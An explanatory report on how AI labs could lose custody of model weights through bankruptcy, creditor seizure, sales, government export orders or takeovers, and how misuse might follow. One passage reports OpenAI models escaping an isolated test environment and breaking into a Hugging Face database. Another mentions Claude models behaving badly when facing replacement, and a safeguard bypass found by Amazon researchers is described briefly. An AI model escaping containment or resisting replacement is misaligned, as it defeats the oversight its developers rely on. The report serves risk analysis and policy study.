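# Loss of institutional control over powerful AI capabilities, and how misuse can follow

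## What does control over a powerful AI model consist of?

The organisation responsible for a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model loses institutional control when it can no longer decide who uses the model or for what. That organisation is usually a company. The few companies that develop the most capable models are known as labs, and each works under a government that can regulate it, buy from it or shut it down. If a lab runs out of money, a government intervenes badly or a state breaks down, a model might reach a harmful actor, meaning a person, group or state that would use it to cause serious harm. The risk depends partly on what the organisation controlled to begin with.

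### Models, weights and safeguards

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes how training sets these weights. The developer feeds the network an immense quantity of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

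Training produces a file of weights, also called parameters. The weights contain the model's capabilities, and anyone with a copy can run it. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is in use, warns that a competitor with a stolen copy could reuse the model, adapt it or sell access to it "at negligible marginal cost". The cost is negligible only compared with that of training, because running a large model still takes expensive chips.

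Inference is running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeats its calculation for each new token.

Safeguards are the measures that prevent harmful use. Developers build some into the model's weights by training it to refuse dangerous requests. They put others around the model: filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and checks on account holders. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system for this reason. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Someone who copies the weights gets everything the model learned, including its tendency to refuse, but none of the surrounding system.

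Most people use powerful models as a service. The weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents, and users send requests over the internet, either through a website or from other software through an application programming interface (API). Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, writes that this lets the developer update the filters, monitor how people use the model, revoke a user's access, or shut the model off. The developer loses all of these options with an open-weight model, one whose weights it has published for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads the model can remove the external filters, retrain it until it stops refusing requests, and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Zhang notes that there are gradations between fully closed and fully open models, but places the important boundary at the publication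 of the weights, because it can't be undone.

In October 2026 the French company Mistral gave up the power to withdraw its largest model, Mistral Large 4. It opened the model to users through its API on 6 October and put the weights on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral could have withdrawn the model during those three weeks, but now it can only close its own service. By Mistral's own measurements, the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests concerning cyberattacks. That figure applies to the weights as published and is weak evidence about a copy that someone has deliberately retrained. The power to withdraw a model also carries a risk for customers, because a developer that can use it to stop a criminal can also cut off a hospital, or be made to by its government. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model,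 Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

Large 4 is also useful because its size is public, unlike that of the leading closed models. The running example here is a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. These are working figures close to Large 4's, for which published figures vary a little. Mistral gives the total as a round trillion. Gerke, in *Large 4*, reported about 49 billion active parameters at the time of the preview, while news.at, citing the documentation for the released version, gives about 52 billion. The active share is small because the model uses a design called a mixture of experts. It contains 128 specialised sub-networks, and only four of them, plus one that is always on, work at any step.

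At one byte per parameter, the example model's file is about 1.05 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, but the file must contain all of them because the next token may need different sub-networks. Storing each number less precisely shrinks the file, though by less than simple arithmetic suggests. Half a byte per parameter would give 525 gigabytes, but Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, reports that the compressed version of Large 4 at roughly that precision takes up about 610 gigabytes. A closed frontier model could well be larger, but it would still be stored as a file.

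### What an institution has to hold

An institution that holds a model's weights has only part of what it needs to control the model. It also needs computers to run the model, access to those computers, people who understand the system, working safeguards, and authority over all of these. Different parties often hold them, and some are much harder to recover than others once lost.

| Component | Who usually holds it | Can the institution reverse a loss? |
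|---|---|---|
| Every copy of the weights | The lab, on its own machines and on rented ones | No. Nobody can recall a copied file |
| The computers | The lab, or a cloud company that rents them out | Usually. The lab can recover machines or rent others |
| Access credentials (passwords, cryptographic keys) | Selected staff at the lab and at its cloud supplier | Yes, by revoking them, though copies made in the meantime remain |
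| Staff who know the system | The lab, for as long as they choose to stay | Partly and slowly, by rehiring or training replacements |
| Safeguards | The lab, for the service it runs | Yes on its own service, no on a copy elsewhere |
| Legal authority to decide | The lab's board and executives, subject to courts and government | Often, through a court, a sale or a new law, if the institutions that settle such things still work |

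The first row is hard to satisfy because of the word "every". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deals with a related problem, how one country could check what another does with its models. It notes that monitoring must cover all inference, because one unobserved copy defeats the purpose. It suggests confining the weights to a small number of physical locations, perhaps the data centre that trained the model and a few others.

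Commercial use makes a model harder to control. Training usually happens on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control. *CloakLM* describes inference as spread across rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites, using model files that stay unchanged through millions of requests. A lab with many customers therefore has many copies to keep track of, some on machines it doesn't own. The cloud company keeps those machines even if the lab stops paying its bills or shuts down.

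Guarding even a few sites well is also difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND to grade the protection of weights. It warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to build. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes hardware that physically enforces custody of the weights, so that fewer people and programs could extract them, but says this would not be a complete solution on its own.

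An administrator can revoke credentials in seconds, but only if someone is still there to do it and knows which credentials exist. Labs also deliberately make access difficult. According to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), Anthropic's security practices include multi-party authorisation, which prevents one person acting alone from getting into the systems that develop and run its models. This is a sensible defence against theft by an employee. In a collapse, however, it might also lock out an official sent to secure the models, if everyone whose approval the system requires has left.

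Control also depends on which models staff can access, as well as on what staff know. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) points out that labs typically use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before any release, and that some employees work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Anthropic began using an early version of its Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, internally by 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. During those six weeks, an outsider who had to take over the company quickly might not have known to ask for it. Control therefore requires a list of which models exist, in which versions and on which machines, because without one nobody can tell whether the first row of the table is intact.

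### Custody and authority

The components of control fall roughly into two groups, custody and authority. Custody is physical and technical possession of the weights and the machines that hold them. Authority is the recognised right to decide who may use a model and how. In a healthy lab the same management has both, so the distinction rarely comes up. Institutional failure can leave them with different people, and the options for responding then depend on who has which.

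If an intruder copies a model's weights, the lab loses custody of that copy but keeps its authority, because it still owns the model and can go to court. Unlike the owner of a stolen physical weapon, the lab also still has the original, so it may not notice the theft for months. Its legal rights give it some protection against a rival company but very little against a criminal group that no court can find. The licence for Large 4 has the same limit, though in that case the owner gave up custody on purpose. news.at reports that anyone who wants to offer the model to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. Registered firms will presumably buy one, but the requirement does little to restrain a group that courts can't reach.

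A court might instead put an insolvent lab under an administrator, or a government might order the lab to hand over its models. Authority over the models then changes hands, but at first custody does not, because the same engineers still have the same passwords and every copy is where it was. This can be fixed, and may take only a few days if the engineers cooperate. Until then, the danger is that the people with working access answer to no one whose instructions they accept, and the new decision-maker does not yet have access.

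It is harder to say who controls a model when two boards each claim to run the company, or two governments each claim to govern the territory where the data centre stands. Staff then have to choose whom to obey, and ordinary security work suffers because revoking an account or shutting down a server means taking sides. Each claimant may also be tempted to copy the weights in case it loses. A claimant that does so could still have the model after the dispute is settled against it.

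So a dispute over authority can end with control fully restored, provided that no copy of the model has left in the meantime. Delaney and colleagues treat the unauthorised copying of weights as a separate category of harm for much the same reason, since it takes the model out of the developer's control entirely. Harm is still possible when the weights have not been copied, because an employee can misuse a model from inside the building, and a new authority that lawfully takes custody may itself be a harmful actor.

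### From failure to harm

For institutional failure to end in misuse, several things have to happen in sequence. An institution fails, in the sense that it loses one or more of the components above. A capability gets out, whether as a file, as working access or in the heads of departing staff. Someone makes it usable, which means finding the chips and the expertise to run it and getting round whatever safeguards came with it. Then harm follows, if that person wants to cause it and the intended victims fail to prevent it. Written as probabilities, with each link conditional on those before it:

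P(harm by this route) = P(failure) × P(escape | failure) × P(usable | failure, escape) × P(harm | failure, escape, usable)

If each of the four terms were one half, a number chosen only for the arithmetic, the product would be about 6%. Multiplying many probabilities tends to give a small result, and there are two reasons to be careful with it. First, the terms are not independent. A civil war that leaves a data centre unguarded may also disable the police and network defenders who would otherwise have stopped the attack. Second, the third term is the probability that anyone at all can make the capability usable, so it rises with each additional person who receives a copy.

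The chain involves people at every step, so it leaves out cases in which an AI system does something harmful that nobody asked it to do. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models, running without guardrails in a test of their hacking ability, escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face. Delaney and colleagues separate autonomous misbehaviour from insider threats, while noting that either could end with the weights outside the lab. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Vetting staff does not prevent a model from acting on its own, and making a model perfectly obedient would also make it more useful to a thief.

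The formula also doesn't account for what would have happened anyway. Even when an institution is working well, its capabilities can spread through theft, deliberate publication, or a competitor working out how to build the same thing. Zhang describes the usual measure, marginal risk, which is how much a given model adds to the danger from what is already available. This is hard to assess in practice because people rarely agree on a baseline, but the extremes are clear enough. Anyone has been able to download the Large 4 weights since 29 October 2026, so a stolen copy has added no risk since then. A copy of Mythos Preview stolen during the weeks when only Anthropic had it might have added a good deal.

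## What happens to the models when a lab fails?

No failed AI company's weights are publicly known to have reached a harmful actor. This is only mildly reassuring, because few companies with models worth stealing have failed, and a theft might have gone unnoticed. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a June 2026 survey by the law firm Morgan Lewis, found virtually no bankruptcies that could guide courts on AI assets. Builder.ai filed for bankruptcy in 2025, but its case mostly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about its technology.

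Character.AI, a platform where people talk to customised chatbots, is a more useful example. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, the filing followed lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. A larger American lab would go through much the same legal process, although Character Technologies isn't a frontier lab and its models probably offer an attacker little that open-weight models don't.

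That process usually takes one of two forms. Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which Character Technologies chose, a company keeps operating while it reorganises its debts or sells itself. Under Chapter 7, it normally stops operating, and a trustee sells its assets and divides the money among the creditors.

### From a cash shortage to a sale

The weights may be at risk well before a court is involved. A lab running out of money still holds its models and pays to guard them, but security brings in no revenue, so it is tempting to cut. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that start-ups burning through their cash take too little care to guard against rare disasters because they worry more about falling behind competitors. He infers this from how investors finance start-ups and hasn't measured it in failing labs, but it seems plausible.

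Staff then start to leave. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, as Trout notes, so an engineer there can resign and join a rival immediately. The weights stay where they were, but fewer people know where all the copies are or would notice an unusual download. Some of Character.AI's staff went to Disney, which then agreed to pay $20 million for some of the company's intellectual property. dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Disney will use these former employees to help keep the platform running during the bankruptcy. This may be good for security because people who understand the system are still working on it, though Disney now employs them. Buyers also want people who understand the system. Dick (2026), in *Character.AI Ch. 11 Tests New Model For Preserving AI Value*, points out that the value of a failed AI venture can depend on unfinished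 technology and the employees who know how to develop it.

Creditors are the next source of pressure. *Bankruptcy as a National Security Risk* (Wu, 2026) describes this pressure on American defence contractors, many of which carry heavy debts after private equity takeovers. Loan agreements often contain cross-default clauses, so missing a payment to one lender puts the borrower in default with others. The lenders can then seize whatever the company pledged as collateral. A lab that has borrowed against all its assets may have pledged its weights too, and a bank that seized them would have custody of a powerful model with no experience of guarding one. The lab's cloud company may also be an unpaid creditor, and it already has the machines that hold the weights. At this point the lab is still responsible for security but may be unable to pay for it.

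Filing for bankruptcy can make the weights safer than they were in the preceding weeks. It triggers an automatic stay, a legal freeze that stops most creditors from seizing property. In Chapter 11 the existing managers normally stay in charge under the court's supervision, so the people who have the passwords keep the authority to use them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on the court filings, reports that nobody had asked for a trustee or an outside examiner at that stage. The bankruptcy estate, meaning everything the company owned when it filed, pays for security from its remaining cash or from new loans. The law ranks the necessary costs of preserving the estate ahead of ordinary unsecured debts.

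The last step is the sale, which Character Technologies expected to complete by late November or early December, roughly seven weeks after filing for bankruptcy. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million and describes Disney's offer as the baseline for an auction. When a sale closes, the buyer takes custody of the models and starts paying to protect them. Someone also has to find and delete the seller's copies, including backups, but by then the seller may have hardly any staff left to do this or check that it was done.

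### What a buyer gets

A court can only sell what the company owned, and ownership of an AI model is unclear. Morgan Lewis explains that US copyright requires a human author and US patents require a human inventor. An algorithm sets a model's weights, so neither fits them well. Labs mainly rely on trade secret law, which protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret. The Bankruptcy Code counts trade secrets as intellectual property, so a lab can sell or license its weights as such.

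Creditors have a reason to pay for security, because leaked weights may lose their trade secret protection, and the estate would then lose what could be its most valuable asset. But creditors lose at most what they hoped to recover from the sale, however much harm a leaked model might do to other people. They may also have little reason to protect an old model that has almost no commercial value, even if it would still be useful to a criminal.

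Section 363 of the Code lets the company sell assets "free and clear", so that the buyer doesn't inherit the seller's debts or other people's claims on the property. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* (2026), an article by two lawyers at the firm, warns that the buyer of a trained model may still face legal risks. If the lab trained it on copyrighted work without permission, the sale order might protect the buyer from liability for the original copying but not for its own later use of the model. If the lab licensed its training data and those licences end with the bankruptcy, the model itself might become legally unusable. Courts haven't settled either point. These risks should lower the price a cautious company will pay, but they matter less to a buyer that doesn't expect American courts to reach it. This could help the wrong bidders win an auction, although the judge still has to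 approve the sale.

Section 365 covers contracts under which both sides still have duties, such as a cloud agreement or a software licence. The bankrupt company can keep such a contract, drop it or transfer it to a buyer, usually even if the contract forbids a transfer. Non-exclusive licences of intellectual property may be an exception, because courts have held that the company can't transfer them without the licensor's consent. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the company can keep a licence that it couldn't transfer. Morgan Lewis lists four circuits where it can't, even if it has no plan to transfer the licence. Two of them cover Delaware and California, where a large American lab would most likely file. A lab that filed there might need a supplier's consent to keep using licensed software, possibly including the software that protects its models.

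The estate may also sell the lab's internal records, even if it doesn't sell the model. The law firm Spencer Fane describes a growing market for such records from failed technology companies, including workplace chats and code repositories, which AI developers want as training data. A frontier lab's records would show how its engineers trained their models and probably where they thought the safeguards were weak. The firm worries mainly about privacy and confidential legal advice, but the records could also help someone build a similar model or defeat the safeguards on a stolen one.

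The Bankruptcy Code provides for outside scrutiny of some sales. If a company wants to sell personal data in a way its privacy policy didn't allow, the court can appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman to report on the consequences. The ombudsman can't veto the sale, but the judge has to consider the report. No equivalent officer assesses whether a model would be dangerous in the buyer's hands.

### Copies held by cloud companies and licensees

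A sale transfers the lab's rights over the model, but copies and backups may already be on machines that belong to others. A cloud company that stores these copies doesn't own them and can't lawfully sell them. Cloud contracts generally provide for deletion after an account closes, and the provider has a commercial reason to free the machines for another customer. Until the copies are deleted, the provider pays for the building and the guards, and the lab's estate owes it for storage. The copies are most vulnerable after the lab's security staff have gone, when old accounts and passwords may still work and nobody is reading the access logs.

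Licensees are in a stronger position. Under section 365(n), if a bankrupt company drops a licence of its intellectual property, the licensee can generally choose to keep its rights and continue paying for them. A firm with a licensed copy of the weights could therefore keep running the model after the lab is gone, at its own expense and without security updates. Spencer Fane notes that parties often litigate over this section, so the outcome of a given case is hard to predict.

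Some of these outside copies are very well guarded. *The classified frontier* (2026), a blog article, describes how, in May 2025, an OpenAI representative and armed guards carried the weights of the company's o3 model into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory runs the model on a supercomputer that is not connected to outside networks. If OpenAI had failed that summer, this copy would have been safer than most of the copies OpenAI held itself.

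Bankruptcy can also increase the number of companies that hold a model. Disney agreed to buy a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, and a non-exclusive licence leaves the estate free to sell the same technology to others. If such a deal includes weights, two companies lawfully hold the model instead of one. A frontier lab's creditors might well prefer this, since selling five licences could raise more than selling the model once, but the weights would then have to be guarded in five places.

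### Foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. Stewart (2020), in *Full Court Press*, argues that bankruptcy sales have let foreign buyers avoid this review. One of her main examples is Molycorp, which owned the only rare-earth mine in the United States. She writes that the Chinese company Shenghe Resources acquired the mining rights in 2017, when Molycorp sold parts of its business in bankruptcy. This overstates Shenghe's role, because the buyer was a consortium led by two American investment firms, in which Shenghe had a minority stake without voting rights. The consortium paid only $20.5 million, so the sale shows how cheaply a foreign company can gain a stake in a sensitive industry through bankruptcy, but not that the United States lost control of the mine.

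Stewart's other cases are also mixed. ATopTech, a chip-design software company, was sold in 2017 to a buyer whose chairman was a Chinese steel magnate. When a rival that was also a creditor asked questions about CFIUS, the buyer got a court order blocking them. Stewart says the sale closed without a review, but adds in a footnote that CFIUS eventually reviewed and approved it. The Chinese car-parts maker Wanxiang dropped a $465 million deal for most of the battery company A123 Systems after members of Congress objected. It then bought most of A123 out of bankruptcy, with CFIUS approval. In an earlier case, a Hong Kong company withdrew its bid for part of the telecoms firm Global Crossing because the bid was unlikely to pass a review. Together, these cases suggest that CFIUS sometimes acted late, and give less support to the idea that bankruptcy let buyers avoid review altogether.

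Congress also changed the law in 2018, confirming that CFIUS can review transactions that arise from a bankruptcy. Stewart was still concerned that few people involved have any reason to ask for a review. The company and its buyer want to close the deal, and the creditors want their money quickly. A losing American bidder might welcome a review but would probably have no standing to demand one. She wrote before the Treasury finished its rules under the act, so enforcement may have improved, but these incentives are the same.

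Delay in reviewing a sale is a bigger problem with model weights than with a mine, because a buyer that the government forces to give up a model can keep a copy. Bidders may also learn a good deal without winning, because bankruptcy is a fairly public process. Stewart describes how companies have to file lists of their assets and contracts, how creditors can question them, and how prospective buyers may inspect technical plans and trade secrets. Judges can seal documents or hear evidence in private if they recognise the risk. It would make sense to let bidders test a frontier model through a supervised API and to withhold the weights from everyone until CFIUS has finished its review.

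CFIUS also reviews only foreign buyers, so an American company with poor security could buy a model without that review. Wu finds a similar gap in the rules for defence contractors. The Anti-Assignment Acts restrict the transfer of a government contract, but they don't stop an owner from selling the company that holds it.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The closest a leading lab has come to sudden collapse was at OpenAI in November 2023, and debt was not the cause. On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees were threatening to join him there unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left. Trout cites the episode as evidence of how much power staff have in an industry where they can change employers freely.

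Microsoft was unusually well placed to take over. It had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, ran OpenAI's models on its own cloud, and held a licence to the technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said during the crisis that Microsoft had the rights it needed to continue the work itself. The full contract wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't check what those rights included or whether they covered the weights of every model.

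If the staff had left, the board would still have had legal authority over the models, but only about a tenth of its workforce to look after them. Microsoft would have had the machines, a licence and most of the people who knew how everything worked. OpenAI's capabilities would probably have moved to a large, established company with its own security teams. That would have been much better than abandonment, but it depended on a partner that already hosted the models and could afford to hire everyone. The crisis also took only a few days, while even a fast bankruptcy sale takes weeks. If a lab without such a partner lost its staff that quickly, there might be nobody left to guard the weights by the time a court was involved.

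### Could a large liability bankrupt a leading lab?

A lab might also fail because its model causes a disaster and a court orders the lab to pay the victims. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, asks which developers could survive a liability of about $20 billion. That is roughly the most cover any company can buy from commercial insurers, whose largest single policies are in the low billions. It isn't meant as an estimate of the damage AI might do.

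Trout thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would survive easily, because each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. The start-ups are more exposed. Much of what they own is algorithms, reputation and staff expertise, which are hard to turn into cash quickly. In 2025 Cohere had annualised revenue of about $100 million and Mistral about $30 million, and Trout considered it very plausible that a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt companies of this size. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money, unless the disaster frightened their investors into selling. He considered Elon Musk's xAI safer because of Musk's fortune.

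Trout's figures date from 2025, when the two largest start-ups were growing very quickly. OpenAI's revenue rose from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024, and the company projected $13 billion for 2025, but it reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024. Its access to investors is better evidence that it could survive a $20 billion liability. In March 2025 investors agreed to put in up to $40 billion, twice that amount, at a valuation of $300 billion. However, they offered that money for growth and might not offer it to pay for a disaster. Anthropic was less able to absorb such a loss. Trout put its annualised revenue at about $2 billion, so a $20 billion judgment would have equalled ten years of revenue at that rate, and a third of its valuation of about $60 billion.

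The argument applies most clearly to smaller developers, but their collapse would usually matter less for misuse. Anyone can already download Mistral's largest model, so its bankruptcy would release little new. A judgment well above $20 billion against a leading lab would be more worrying. Trout expects existing insurance policies to exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, so the lab would have to pay much of the judgment itself, just as investors were losing confidence in it.

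Even then, a rescue or a purchase seems more likely than abandonment, because a frontier lab has customers, scarce chips and researchers whom every competitor would like to hire. Trout adds that US administrations of both parties have come to see the industry as critical to the economy and national security, which makes it hard for a government to refuse help. The government could offer loans, contracts or a bailout, or in the extreme case take over the lab. The main doubt is that the public might want to punish a lab that had caused a catastrophe. Trout accepts that a regulatory backlash would make a bailout less likely. An industry-wide slump would also weaken the rivals that might otherwise buy the lab.

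A sale doesn't guarantee that the models will be managed responsibly either. Trout suggests that a start-up that stalls will probably have to shut down or sell to owners who want faster growth. Those owners would presumably protect the weights as a commercial secret, but they might be less willing to pay for monitoring or to turn away profitable customers who pose a risk.

### When nobody wants the weights

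Labs also have old models that earn little or nothing, and a buyer may not want them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep, for at least as long as it exists, the weights of every model it releases or uses significantly in-house. Its reasons included the needs of researchers and users, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and tests in which Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's constitution for Claude repeats the promise. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

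In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom objects that preserving a model's weights could be reckless. Developers often discover new abilities in a model months after releasing it. If one of these turned out to be extremely dangerous, such as skill in designing biological weapons, he argues that Anthropic ought to be free to destroy the weights, because someone could steal any copy it kept. As a compromise, a reader of his post suggested keeping the model offline in a maximum-security facility, where researchers could study it, and setting a date for its permanent deletion.

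The pledge doesn't cover what happens after Anthropic ceases to exist. "At minimum" allows for longer preservation, but the company hasn't named a successor or said who would pay. A public promise might not bind a buyer, and this one doesn't specify whether a trustee should sell, store or delete the old models. Deleting them would probably be safest if nobody could guard them properly, but destroying something a bidder would pay for is hard to reconcile with a trustee's duty to raise money for creditors. A wind-down plan could settle the question while the lab still had money and staff.

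Without a plan, the trustee might abandon the models. Bankruptcy law lets a trustee abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth, and a retired model that needs expensive protection could easily qualify. The US Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), a case about a bankrupt waste-oil company whose trustee had abandoned a contaminated site and ended its guard service. The Court held that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of state laws designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. This limit would cover model weights only if a state had a law that treats an unguarded copy as such a hazard.

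## Can government intervention weaken control?

A government can disrupt control of a model even when the lab that holds it is solvent and well run. It might restrict who can use the model, take over the lab or sabotage a lab in another country. The government might also break down. Of these cases, only a restriction on access is publicly known to have happened to a leading lab, so there is much less evidence on the others.

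### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, who use it to find and fix software flaws. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order covered its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the loss of access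 weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. The department can send one without consulting the public. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. US law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which is why the order applied even within Anthropic's offices.

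Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when technology might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither ground fits the letter easily. The letter covered foreigners of every nationality, but the regulation concerns particular countries. The department had also advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely isn't an export if no code or technology is transferred. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

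The legal case for restricting access was probably strongest for Anthropic's own staff. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that an ordinary user never sees a model's weights, but that giving an employee direct access to them probably does count as releasing technology. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the weights might bar some of the researchers the company needed to fix the flaws that worried the government. He argued that it would also make it very difficult for American labs to recruit foreign talent in the long run.

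The government gave several reasons for acting. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes the letter, which Reuters saw. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Officials had also learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's conduct and a loss of trust. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in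 July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he admitted that other departments hadn't reviewed the order, but said the law didn't require them to.

Officials also worried about who already had access. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that the White House had Anthropic cut off a South Korean partner over alleged links to China, which the partner denied. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The evidence for this is unclear, and Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks.

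Anthropic thought the order was out of proportion. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon's technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but if it is right, the technique gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. The result doesn't address the separate concern about Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

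The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that, under the terms, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which by its own figures blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

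The order changed who could use the models but did not move the weights. Neither Anthropic nor Thomas and colleagues mention any leak resulting from it, and the suspected Chinese access came before the order. The recall worked because Anthropic still held the weights. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, warns that an order issued after release may fail if the weights are already known.

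Excluding staff created the clearest security risk. Anthropic's foreign employees couldn't use Mythos 5 for two weeks, and Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* notes that the company has many such employees. It is unclear whether the order also stopped foreign security engineers from working on the servers holding the weights. Anthropic still managed to build and test a new filter in that time, so the damage was probably small. The damage could be much greater if such an order lasted for months or arrived during a break-in. For example, if four members of a ten-person security team were foreign nationals, the other six might have 90 minutes to take over their work.

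The episode may also discourage companies from reporting flaws. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and supplies it, and its findings led to the shutdown of Anthropic's best products. Another company in that position might tell the lab but not the government, or delay telling anyone. Anthropic's new commitments reduce this danger by requiring Anthropic itself to report malicious activity, but the threat of another shutdown gives it a reason to interpret that duty narrowly.

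### A government takeover

Governments can take control of a lab gradually. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes this happening in stages. The government first demands information and tests, then sets conditions on the release of models, and later brings the lab into classified work and directs some of its computing capacity. It would seize the lab outright only if those measures failed or there was a crisis. According to the article, seizure is unlikely in the United States for now because it would raise difficult questions about compensation and the constitution. Labs will probably become more like defence contractors instead, privately owned but closely supervised.

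Several things could change that, including a model whose abilities are widely recognised as dangerous, a major training run that officials discover too late, or a sudden Chinese breakthrough. The armed forces might also come to depend on a model and demand guaranteed access to it. In most of these situations officials would be in a hurry, which would make it easier to lose track of copies and passwords.

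To take custody of a model, a government has to guard the machines that already hold the weights or move the weights to its own machines. The example model's 1.05-terabyte file would take only about 14 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Finding and deleting the lab's copies takes much longer, as it does after a bankruptcy sale, and until that is done, more places need guarding than before the takeover. The government might not want to delete the commercial copies if hospitals and banks depend on them.

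Intervention may also create doubt about who is in charge. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. His commerce secretary asked the companies' presidents to stay on and run the mills for the government. Less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had lacked the authority, and the owners got their mills back. Keeping the existing managers would also make sense if the government seized an AI lab, since the security staff would go on taking instructions from people they know. But while a court considered the case, an engineer told to hand over a password might not know whether the instruction was lawful. If the government copied the model weights during that time, the court could not undo the seizure as easily as it did with the steel mills.

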